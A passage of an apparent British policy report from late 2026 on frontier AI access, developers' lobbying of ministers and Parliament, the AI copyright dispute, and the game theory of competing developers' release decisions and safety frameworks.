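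The American government cited national security and a flaw that it thought adversaries could use to get round the models' safeguards. A British startup that had built its product on Fable 5 that week lost access to the model without notice, and so did its American competitors. If Anthropic had been able to separate its customers by nationality, only foreign customers would have lost access.

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend trying to get British access restored. A source close to President Trump said there was "zero chance" of that (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). A peer who advises the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, later said in the Lords that people had known "for a while" that this might happen (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*).

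The dispute cooled within days. After meeting company leaders at the G7 summit in France, Trump said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. The White House and the company began working on a way to judge how serious such flaws are. RUSI says that the leaders at the summit didn't discuss the order, and there is no sign that Britain's request made a difference. By 9 November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 for anyone to use, so a general ban on foreigners using its leading models was no longer in force. A separate White House reversal in October concerned testing by British officials. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, calls it "a big win for the UK".

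GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than regulation. In early 2026, before the June order, the only models it found missing from Britain and the EU were those that developers had released to selected organisations.

This weakens Reynolds's argument but doesn't refute it. Britain can lose the newest models overnight without having any frontier law, but a British Act could add a second way of losing them, and the two might be connected. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules discriminated against American companies. The most worrying response to a British testing law might therefore come from the White House, which can cut off every American developer's models at once. If a single developer stayed away for commercial reasons, British startups could switch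 to its competitors.

Reynolds did not say which of these he had in mind, though the answer affects what ministers should do. They could reassure developers with time limits and smaller fines, but the US government would want to know whether the law singled out American companies. A British law would be easier to defend if it applied equally to Chinese models and accepted American tests.

### Building models at home

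In a statement reported by MLex, the Commons science committee concluded from the American restrictions that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology. It criticised the government for having no framework for technology partnerships. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

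One response is to build a British frontier model. In June an industry coalition announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model" with BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and others. A model trained and run in Britain by a British company would keep working if the US government issued another order like Lutnick's. Google DeepMind is based in London but offers less protection because its owner is American. An order worded like Lutnick's could bar its British researchers from using a model they had helped to build.

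Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of training, though it is the cost people mention most. According to the Carnegie Endowment, British industrial electricity prices are three times American levels. Suppose each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and American power costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. An hour of chip time then uses about 11 cents of electricity in America and 34 cents in Britain. If renting the chip costs $2 an hour in America, the British price would be about $2.22, or 11% more. That would add roughly $16 million to a $140 million training run.

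A determined government could pay that. It would have more trouble finding the chips, the researchers and a site with a grid connection. About 80% of Britain's working data centre capacity is in London, and promised investment in the north-east has been slow to arrive. A run of that size also only just reaches the threshold at which the American state laws apply, and matching the leading models of late 2026 would very likely cost much more. The developer would then need another run for the next generation. The Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million would pay for about four of the $140 million runs, with little left for salaries.

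A British model would still depend on America for its hardware, so calling it "fully sovereign" is an exaggeration. Nearly all advanced AI training uses chips designed by American companies, and the US government can restrict access to those too. If it did, Britain's existing machines would keep working, which would give it time to respond.

A British frontier developer would remove one objection to a testing law, because there would be a company that Parliament could easily regulate. It would also give ministers a new reason to regulate the industry lightly, particularly if they had put public money into the developer.

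Open-weight models would protect Britain against losing access, because nobody can withdraw a copy that is already on a British server. Singapore has built its national programme on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, which it adapted to local needs. Britain could do the same with a Chinese, French or American model for a small fraction of the cost of starting from scratch. The result would be less capable than the best closed models, which matters a lot for cyber defence but much less for drafting letters. Officials would also have to check a foreign model for hidden weaknesses before using it in hospitals.

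The Leeds company that sells referral letters could prepare for a cut-off. It could test its product on an open-weight model every few months, keep a version that works, and arrange in advance to rent the computers to run it. This might take an engineer a week each time, and would protect the company if Anthropic, the White House or Parliament cut off its access. Startups whose agents need the best model have no such fallback, so Reynolds's warning should be taken seriously for them.

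## How AI developers lobby ministers and Parliament

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, warned that a testing law could deprive Britain of new models. His warning suits developers that don't want such a law, but that doesn't mean they persuaded him. He could have reached the same view by looking at where British firms buy their AI.

Lobbying means communicating with people in government to influence their decisions. The official definition, which ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) quotes, covers contact with ministers, civil servants and special advisers "wherever it takes place". (ACOBA, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, vetted new jobs for former ministers and officials until the government closed it in October 2025.) Access is the chance to put a case to those people. Lobbyists have influence if what they say changes a decision. Regulatory capture means an industry shapes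 the rules to serve itself rather than the public.

Lobbying and access don't prove influence, because a developer might have ten meetings with a minister who already agreed with it, or who never gave way. Better evidence would be a final text closer to what the company wanted than the draft from before the meetings. Even that wouldn't prove capture, because the public may also gain if, for example, a developer persuades officials to correct a badly written definition. Capture can also leave no final text to compare, since an industry may want ministers to drop a bill altogether.

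### The routes to a decision

AI developers lobby most visibly by meeting ministers. On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to discuss how to develop and govern AI safely, and the government announced the meeting at the time.

Companies can also approach special advisers, the political appointees who work closely with ministers. An adviser who sees the prime minister every day may be more useful to a lobbyist than a junior minister. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) cites a May 2026 Guardian report that Keir Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies.

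Anyone can respond to a public consultation, as thousands of people did when ministers asked about copyright in December 2024. Trade bodies respond on behalf of many firms and publish their own demands. For example, ACT (2026), the app developers' association, set out what it wanted from British ministers on AI, app stores and finance for small firms.

Cooperation agreements bring a developer into regular contact with officials. In February 2025 the government signed a memorandum with Anthropic that covers using Claude in public services, research with AISI and tools for British startups. Anthropic therefore supplies the government, advises it and would have to obey any frontier AI law it passed. The government also learns a lot from this arrangement. But ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak describes the memorandum as a "non-binding collaborative partnership", and the government found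 that it couldn't enforce the agreement when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI.

Investment pledges give ministers good news to announce and a reason not to upset the investor. In September 2025 the government said that an AI Growth Zone in north-east England could attract up to £20 billion, but nobody had committed that money. The science department later explained that the figure was an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, according to *Zoned by the Applicants*, a newsletter by EuropeanPowell (2026), who advised on the research that uncovered the explanation.

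The government also promised 4,000 jobs there. The local council told Foxglove, a legal campaign group, that the number came from QTS, the company that wanted to build the data centres. Officials then scaled up figures from the same project to predict 5,000 jobs in South Wales. This is better evidence of influence than a list of meetings, because a company's figure ended up in the government's case for the policy.

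Developers lobby Parliament by giving evidence to committees, as several did in October 2026, and by writing to MPs. On 27 November Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for the full version of a report by METR, an independent AI evaluator, on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's British business, refused on 4 December because the missing parts were commercially sensitive. Her letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), also promoted chief executive Dario Amodei's principles for AI safety legislation. Byrne replied that day in a letter of the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Committees can formally demand documents, but they have little power over a company that keeps its documents in California.

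Some peers also work for lobbying firms. In March 2025, *Public affairs firms employ 11 peers, despite industry code* (Neilan and Mian, 2025) found 11 peers at six firms that had signed a code against employing legislators to lobby. One of the firms, Lodestone, lobbied for the American software company Palantir. Lord Watson sat on Lodestone's advisory council and was also a paid adviser to Palantir. The reporters did not suggest that any of the peers had lobbied or broken parliamentary rules.

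### From Downing Street to Anthropic

Anthropic has hired three people who were close to the centre of British AI policy. The first was Lord Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, who left Downing Street in May 2024 and joined the company's external affairs team a year later, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). He had attended the May 2023 meeting as an observer and told the committee that this was his only contact with Anthropic while in government.

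ACOBA accepted the move with conditions. For two years after leaving government, Booth-Smith could not lobby it, contact it for Anthropic, or advise the company on government contracts or on policies he had worked on. The government could still contact him. Counting from his departure, those limits ended in May 2026. The ban on using confidential government information has no end date, and the House of Lords code still forbids peers to lobby for pay.

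Sunak became a part-time adviser to Anthropic in October 2025 and said he would give his pay to charity. ACOBA worried that people could see the appointment as giving the company unfair access, particularly during a debate about how to regulate AI. It barred him from lobbying and restricted him to advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics that did not conflict with his time as prime minister. Those limits lasted for two years after he left office in July 2024 and have also expired, but MPs, like peers, may not lobby for pay.

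AI changes quickly, so what Booth-Smith and Sunak knew about policy in 2024 is probably of little use two years later, but their contacts stay useful for longer. ACOBA could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and its work has since passed to other bodies. In *The Anti-Corruption Strategy*, the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption asks for the new Ethics and Integrity Commission to have a basis in law and to report to Parliament instead of the prime minister.

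Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused far more trouble. He wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, advised Starmer on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. In early September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, responsible for dealing with governments outside North America (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). He planned to keep the ARIA job.

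Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter published by the House of Commons. Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair two days later. He said he didn't want his new job at Anthropic to become a distraction, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Onwurah said questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

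Chris McDonald, the science minister, gave the official reply on 18 September (McDonald, 2026). Officials had known about the job since 31 July. In August they agreed that Clifford could stay at ARIA if he took no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. After the resignation, McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November under tighter terms. Until then, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald also asked officials to look for ways the department could handle conflicts of interest better.

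These safeguards protected ARIA's grants, but the letter did not restrict what Clifford could say to ministers about AI law on Anthropic's behalf. Onwurah had also asked whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by keeping a person out of certain decisions, and McDonald did not answer directly.

The opinion article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) argues that British startups must now compete with a very well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion. No startup with 12 staff could hire someone like Clifford, but there is no evidence that he wrote the Action Plan to help Anthropic, and banning such moves would make it harder to recruit experts. AISI itself hires from the companies it tests, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. A longer ban on lobbying after leaving government would limit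 how people use their contacts without stopping them from taking technical jobs.

### Counting the meetings

Transparency International UK, an anti-corruption group, searched official records for meetings about AI and found 42 in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. These totals include meetings with British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament, but not with Westminster MPs who aren't ministers.

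Part of the rise is due to the low starting point. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so for most of that year few organisations had a reason to talk to ministers about AI. The count also covers anyone who discussed AI, including critics, and ministers may have requested some of the meetings. It is good evidence that lobbying about AI has grown a lot, but it can't show how much of the lobbying came from frontier developers.

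Transparency International UK also looked at what lobbyists wanted, but only in Scotland. Of 103 meetings there since 2022, 63% were about promoting wider use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9% were about risks. If the pattern is similar in London, ministers there hear far more about AI's potential economic benefits than about its risks.

The closest equivalent figures for Westminster cover data centres. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) found that 84% of ministers' meetings with outside groups on the subject between July 2024 and June 2026 were with businesses or their trade associations. Spotlight on Corruption sent 40 freedom of information requests to 18 public bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026). Ministers and the most senior officials met 137 businesses and no environmental groups.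 Ministers met two community groups, in both cases after deciding to put a Growth Zone in the group's area.

A government that wants data centres has to talk to the companies that build them, so it is no surprise that most of the meetings were with businesses. It is harder to defend having no meetings with environmental groups, because data centres use a lot of water and electricity that other people need. A government spokesperson said that ministers welcomed environmental groups' views. O'Malley's *What even is an 'AI growth zone', anyway?* explains that the Growth Zones were Clifford's idea before they became government policy, so the companies may have been lobbying more over where the zones went than over whether to have them.

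Spotlight on Corruption also counted 38 ministers and senior civil servants whom AI companies hired during the two years, so moves like Clifford's were probably not rare.

### What the lobbying register leaves out

Britain has had a statutory register of lobbyists since 2015, but it covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients. OpenAI's own employees can lobby a minister without appearing on it. At most 4% of the organisations in departments' published lists of meetings are on the register, according to Transparency International UK.

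| Contact | What the public can find out |
|---|---|
| A formal meeting with a minister | The organisation's name and a short description, usually months later |
| A minister's emails, WhatsApp messages or unplanned calls with a lobbyist | Usually nothing, unless someone obtains them through freedom of information or a leak |
| A lobbyist's meeting with a special adviser | Usually nothing |
| A consultant who lobbies a minister or a department's top official | The client's name, on the register |
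| A developer's employee who lobbies a minister | Only the minister's record, if there was a formal meeting |
| A meeting with a backbench MP or peer | Usually nothing, though members must declare payments and gifts |

In November 2026 the Guardian reported that Palantir had lobbied a former health minister, Zubir Ahmed, over WhatsApp about using its software on patients' records held by family doctors. The public found out only because a campaign group asked for the messages.

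American law requires companies to publish what they spend on lobbying, so Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, could report that Meta spent $5.9 million in Washington between July and September 2026. Britain has no such rule, so nobody can produce an equivalent figure for London. Britain also scores below the OECD average on conflicts of interest. According to OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), it meets 56% of the criteria for rules, compared with an average of 80%, and 22% of the criteria for putting them into practice, compared with 45%.

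Publishing special advisers' meetings every month, as Spotlight on Corruption recommends, would be cheap and would fill one of the largest gaps.

### Who pays for the voice of startups?

Trade bodies that speak for small firms often take money from large ones. ACT says it represents startups and small businesses, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple provided more than half of its money. Google has funded Engine, the American startup lobby, and reportedly funded the Startup Coalition in its earlier years, when it was called Coadec. techUK's paying members include large and small technology companies. The Federation of Small Businesses, by contrast, depends mainly on subscriptions from small firms.

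The funding matters most when a trade body's position matches its funder's. ACT welcomed the competition authority's decision not to make Apple and Google allow "sideloading" (installing apps from outside the official stores). Apple has fought sideloading for years. ACT argues that small developers benefit from customers' trust in the official stores. That may be true, but those stores also charge small developers commission.

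ACT's positions on AI suit large companies less well. It wants everyone in the supply chain to share responsibility for safety so that the burden doesn't fall on small firms, whereas many large developers use contracts to pass liability on. It complains that a government technology project in Barnsley works only with large companies, and it opposes concentrating public funding on startups that might become unicorns. But it agrees with many large developers that the EU's AI Act goes too far and that innovators need data from many sources. Apple is not one of the leading frontier developers, so its funding of ACT is a poor guide to what ACT would say about duties on frontier developers.

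The Startup Coalition also disagrees with incumbents on some issues, as its support for Open Banking showed. Ministers could ask any such body who its largest funders are and whether it has ever asked for something they opposed. These bodies have said too little about duties for frontier AI developers for anyone to compare their views with the developers'.

### Campaigners, musicians and Washington

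Campaign groups also lobby Parliament. ControlAI, which wants binding rules on superintelligence, had won the support of more than 100 MPs and peers by December 2025. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed a letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul safety promises over the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Like the companies, these groups brief MPs and draft letters, and their staff don't appear on the register. They have far less money than Google and no models to withhold, but they can offer MPs a cause that many voters support.

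The American government has more to bargain with. Days before Andy Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). This suggests that the diplomats were considering Washington's likely reaction before Burnham had announced a policy, though it doesn't prove that he changed any, since diplomats routinely reassure allies. Britain has also lobbied Washington, and Stan reported that Starmer's government asked unsuccessfully for an exemption from the American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models.

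### The copyright dispute

Copyright is the best British test of whether lobbying by AI developers succeeds, because ministers initially proposed something close to what the developers wanted. Commercial developers who copy protected works to train a model in Britain generally need a licence. A Conservative government proposed a broad exception in 2022 but dropped it after protests from the creative industries.

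Labour tried again with a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the consultation's four options.

| Option | Effect | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Leave the law as it is | Few respondents |
| 1 | Strengthen copyright and require a licence in all cases | Most creators and rights holders |
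| 2 | Allow training on protected works, with few restrictions | OpenAI, Google and others in the technology sector |
| 3 | Allow training unless the owner opts out, and make developers more open about their data | Ministers, at first |

Creators argued that developers would use their work without paying and then compete with them. They thought an opt-out would be impractical because a photographer, for example, can't easily find every online copy of a picture and attach a notice to it. They also wanted the law to require developers to disclose their training data, because otherwise owners can't tell whether anyone has used their work. Technology companies accepted some disclosure but wanted it to be general and designed by the industry. OpenAI and Google argued for a broader exception than the one ministers preferred. Some AI firms and researchers objected that option 3 would leave Britain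 stricter than its competitors.

Developers also paid for research on the question. Meta funded *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief about Europe that discloses the funding on its first page. The brief argues that an opt-out is a reasonable compromise but that an unrestricted exception would produce larger economic gains. It points out that creators would keep their rights over what a model produces. Those rights would help a songwriter whose song a model reproduces, but not one who loses work to a model that writes similar songs.

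The government received 11,520 responses. Only 3% of respondents supported option 3, which ministers preferred, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The responses show that the creative industries could mobilise thousands of people, while option 3 had few active supporters. They don't measure public opinion, because many people sent or adapted template letters from campaign groups.

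Sir Paul McCartney and Sir Elton John joined the campaign, according to International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). The campaign was most successful in the House of Lords, where Baroness Kidron led an attempt to add transparency duties to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The Lords and the Commons sent the bill back and forth until the government offered a compromise. According to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), ministers promised an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright by 18 March 2026. The creative industries did not win the transparency duties, but they forced the government to justify its plan.

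Ministers then set up working groups with creators, AI companies and academics, and held meetings with MPs and peers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, published both documents on the day of the deadline (Kendall, 2026). She told MPs that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament). The reasons given in the report included the strength of opposition, the lack of agreement and weak evidence that an exception would bring much AI investment to Britain.

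Neither side got what it had asked for. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that the law stayed essentially the same. Ministers promised further work on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face), labels for AI content, creators' control over their work and support for independent creators. SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026) noted that the government responded in May to a Lords committee's report on the subject. The response did not settle the dispute.

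In July 2026, after Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with American authors over pirated books, publishers urged ministers to make AI companies pay for licences (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic payout piles pressure on UK ministers in AI copyright row*). More than 10,000 people signed Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for compulsory disclosure. The government replied in August that it would look at "best practice". By 13 October it was unclear which minister was in charge, and Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, asked who it was and when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would begin (House of Commons, 2026, *AI and copyright*).

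The companies with the best access to ministers lost the vote in the Lords and then lost the government's support. The creative industries had famous supporters, an organised membership and a bill they could amend. Campaigners for frontier safety have had no such bill for most of the period since 2024, because ministers never introduced the one they had promised.

The stalemate over copyright harms British startups more than it harms large developers, which already train their models abroad. A startup that wants to train a model in Manchester would gain more than OpenAI from an affordable collective licence, which would let it pay one organisation to use many creators' work.

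### Do incumbents want rules that shut out rivals?

Critics of frontier AI laws often suspect that large developers want them. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in 1983 how this could work. A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided that the rule hurts its rivals more. The yearly gain to an incumbent is

gain = m × S + p × Q − C

S is the sales the developer wins from rivals that shrink or close, and m is the share of those sales it keeps as profit. If weaker competition lets the developer raise its price by p, it also earns an extra p on each of the Q units it already sells. C is its cost of complying.

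Suppose a rule costs every developer £2 million a year and a startup with £10 million in sales closes as a result. If one incumbent won half of those sales and kept 50% of them as profit, it would gain £2.5 million, £500,000 more than the rule cost it. But if four incumbents split all of the startup's sales equally, each would gain only £1.25 million, less than the rule cost it. If ten such startups closed, each incumbent would gain £12.5 million, far more than the rule cost it. So the strategy pays when a rule removes many rivals, or when prices rise. A narrow law that applies only to companies already at the frontier would do little to remove rivals or raise prices.

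The theory makes predictions that people can compare with what companies have done, mostly in America and Europe.

| If incumbents wanted to shut out small rivals, they would | What happened |
|---|---|
| Ask for costly rules | OpenAI called for licences in 2023 |
| Want the rules to cover small developers | OpenAI asked Congress to spare them, and Anthropic backed a law with a revenue threshold |
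| Support strict bills that might pass | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic moved towards supporting it after amendments |
| Meet resistance from open-weight developers | Meta and the French company Mistral objected strongly |

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licences. A licence is a barrier to entry, since a new company can't sell anything until it has one. But Altman also said that the rules shouldn't stop smaller companies and open-source developers from innovating. The effect on them would have depended on how capable a model had to be before it needed a licence, and he didn't propose a precise threshold.

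OpenAI's later lobbying fits badly with the theory that it wanted regulation to burden its rivals with compliance work. In June 2023 Time reported that the company had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have applied to it. In 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should deal with frontier safety instead of the states, and in 2025 it asked the White House to protect developers from state laws. A company trying to burden its rivals would have had good reason to support at least one of these measures. It seems more likely that OpenAI wanted a single set of light rules.

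Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused. Anthropic was the most supportive of new legislation. Contrary to what the simple theory predicts, it endorsed SB 53, whose revenue threshold spares startups.

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. His concern was reasonable for open-weight models. If a law held developers liable for whatever users did, an open-weight developer couldn't protect itself by cutting off a customer. Exempting developers below a certain size wouldn't solve this problem, because large open-weight developers couldn't cut off customers either.

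But open-weight developers have interests as well. Meta was publishing its models' weights when LeCun made the accusation. Mistral, which complained about rules favouring American giants, lobbied in late 2023 to soften the AI Act's rules on foundation models. It had recruited Cédric O, a former French digital minister, who helped with the lobbying. The American companies also recruit from government.

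This record doesn't rule out a subtler version of the theory. A law requiring safety work costs least for companies that already do it, so Anthropic could gain an advantage over Meta even if the law exempted every startup. Anthropic's latest proposal is harder to judge. White told MPs that Amodei wants a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A limit that applied equally to everyone could help to keep the current leaders in front, while one that applied only to the leaders would give their competitors a chance to catch up.

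MPs can judge a proposed AI rule without knowing companies' motives, which lobbying doesn't reveal. A rule may protect the public even if incumbents support it for selfish reasons, and may be badly designed even if they oppose it. MPs can check whether a small developer could comply cheaply, whether the rule needlessly excludes open-weight models, and whether the companies it covers wrote the tests. Their next opportunity to do so will be the regulations under the Cyber Bill's AI clause. If ministers publish their first draft and every developer's response to it, MPs will be able to see which changes the companies requested and which of those ministers made.

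## How developers reconcile competition with concern about harm

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three companies have released stronger models since. A developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose money by slowing down alone, so these releases don't prove that the signatories didn't mean it, as critics sometimes claim.

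In evidence published by the House of Commons, a witness told MPs in April 2026 that ChatGPT had set off "a race between companies" as well as between countries. The witness said the big AI companies were making no profit and expected those with the most money to win. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic are under more pressure than Google, which can pay for its models with advertising revenue.

### Two firms and one launch date

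Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, can each release a new model now or test it for another three months. If they release at the same time, each earns £100 million. If only one releases early, it earns £140 million and the other earns £60 million. But an early release might cause a serious incident, which would damage trust in both companies. This risk costs each company an average of £30 million per early release.

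If Alpha goes early alone, it makes £140 million minus £30 million, or £110 million, and Beta makes £30 million. If both go early, each makes £100 million minus £60 million, or £40 million. The table lists Alpha's result first, in millions of pounds.

| | Beta waits | Beta releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha waits | 100, 100 | 30, 110 |
| Alpha releases early | 110, 30 | 40, 40 |

Alpha makes £10 million more by releasing early, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. So both release early and make £40 million each, when they could have made £100 million each by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If each early release also does an average of £50 million of damage to outsiders, the two releases do £100 million of damage, and neither company pays for it.

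AI developers compete again with every new model, which encourages cooperation because a company that stops cooperating on one release can expect its rivals to do the same on the next. But cooperation is harder to sustain among five or six companies than between two, and harder still if one of them thinks the next model could put it permanently ahead.

Developers also take a legal risk if they sign a contract with each other to wait. British competition law bans many agreements between rivals that restrict competition, although it exempts some that benefit consumers. In 2023 the Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on which environmental agreements it would allow. Similar guidance on AI safety would cost very little and would clarify whether developers could agree on, say, a minimum testing period.

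### How fines, lawsuits and reputation change the choice

Alpha's gain from going early is only £10 million in this example, so a fairly small penalty would remove it.

| What changes | Alpha's gain from going early if Beta waits | If Beta goes early |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £10 million | £10 million |
| A £100 million fine, with a 20% chance of being caught | −£10 million | −£10 million |
| Liability for all the damage to outsiders | −£40 million | −£40 million |
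| The same liability, with 90% passed to customers by contract | £5 million | £5 million |
| Customers punish a company that goes early alone | −£5 million | £10 million |

Both companies are better off with a binding rule than without one, so a developer might sincerely ask for a law that restricts it. But the rule has to apply to both. If Alpha obeys a British law and Beta ignores it, Alpha ends up with £30 million, the worst result in the first table. This is the strongest part of Jonathan Reynolds's case against acting alone.

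Liability discourages Alpha from rushing a release without anyone having to set a testing period, because Alpha has to take the damage into account. This stops working if Alpha can make its customers pay for the damage. The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, and its complaint about developers' contracts matters for safety as well as fairness. A developer that has passed 90% of the liability to application startups still gains by rushing, though only half as much as it would with no liability.

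Reputation is less reliable. The last row assumes that a company that goes early alone loses £15 million because some customers put off buying from it. If both go early, customers have no safer company to compare them with, and neither company loses that money. Each company then does what it expects the other to do, so public promises to wait could be useful, provided that rivals believe them.

### Safety frameworks and who decides to stop

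A safety framework is a developer's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its most important part is the level of danger at which the developer promises to withhold a model or stop developing it.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework had two levels. A model rated "High" needed safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needed them during development, and OpenAI was to halt development until it had specified safeguards adequate for that level. OpenAI was still able to release GPT-6.2 Astra, which was rated "Critical", because it had set the conditions for release itself and decided that it had met them.

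In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Google DeepMind's framework from the same month required an internal committee to accept a written safety case before the general release of a model with certain dangerous abilities. Under both frameworks, the people who decide whether to hold back a model work for the company that would lose sales by doing so.

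Companies can also rewrite these frameworks. Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and promised to delay development only if it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that one company pausing would not make the world safer while its competitors carried on. The first table supports that argument, which is also a good reason not to rely on a framework in place of a law.

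California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and allows them to be fined if they don't. A developer that makes an important change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It can still avoid a breach by lowering its standard first, but it has to do so publicly. Parliament could adopt the same duty with little extra work for developers, since they already have the documents, but each company would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

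Companies do sometimes pause their work. OpenAI was pausing training in early October 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 30 November, David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the foreign secretary about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. In an answer published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister said that AISI continued to test the most capable models before deployment, but did not confirm or discuss the pause. MPs can't easily judge a pause that ministers won't discuss, because they can't tell what danger prompted it or what would end it.

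### Clauses about rivals

Some frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's October 2024 framework had a similar clause, under which the company would also press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

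Meta's word "uniquely" can have the same effect. Once a competitor's model gives an attacker the same help, Meta's model no longer provides that help uniquely and may fall below the stopping point without becoming any safer.

The argument for these clauses is that Alpha protects hardly anyone by withholding its model if criminals can already use Beta's. This is sometimes true, particularly when Beta has published the weights, but a second dangerous model usually adds some risk. It may have different weaknesses, it gives attackers a fallback if Beta tightens its controls, and competition makes both models cheaper. In the example above, Alpha's decision to follow Beta raises the average damage to outsiders from £50 million to £100 million.

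A clause about rivals could also discourage the first early release. Beta makes £110 million if it releases early and Alpha keeps waiting, but only £40 million if Alpha responds at once. If Beta expects that response, it does better to wait. This works only if Beta believes Alpha will respond quickly and each company can see what safeguards the other is using. Outsiders can rarely see those safeguards, so one company may wrongly conclude that the other has weakened them and then weaken its own. An independent tester with access to both companies could prevent this mistake, and AISI could fill that role without being a regulator.

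### Releasing a model to a chosen few

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to about 50 organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

Limiting a release to selected customers is easier for a developer than delaying it entirely, because the developer can still charge those customers, attract investors and learn from real use. This makes a company under commercial pressure more likely to adopt the precaution. The later Fable and Mythos pairs apply the same idea permanently.

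The benefit lasts only until a competitor catches up, which can happen quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the first version of Mythos Preview on one of AISI's cyber ranges. An organisation that takes six months to install security updates gains little from a head start of a few weeks.

The developer also decides who gets protected first. Large American companies were well represented in the first group, and when Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, British ones had to wait. Developers are unlikely to choose a hospital trust or a startup with 12 staff. Ministers could negotiate places for British hospitals, utilities and small security firms in any future limited release, and developers might well agree, because they would give up very little.

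### Is it safer if a careful company leads?

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for safety-focused developers to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. It also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its precautions.

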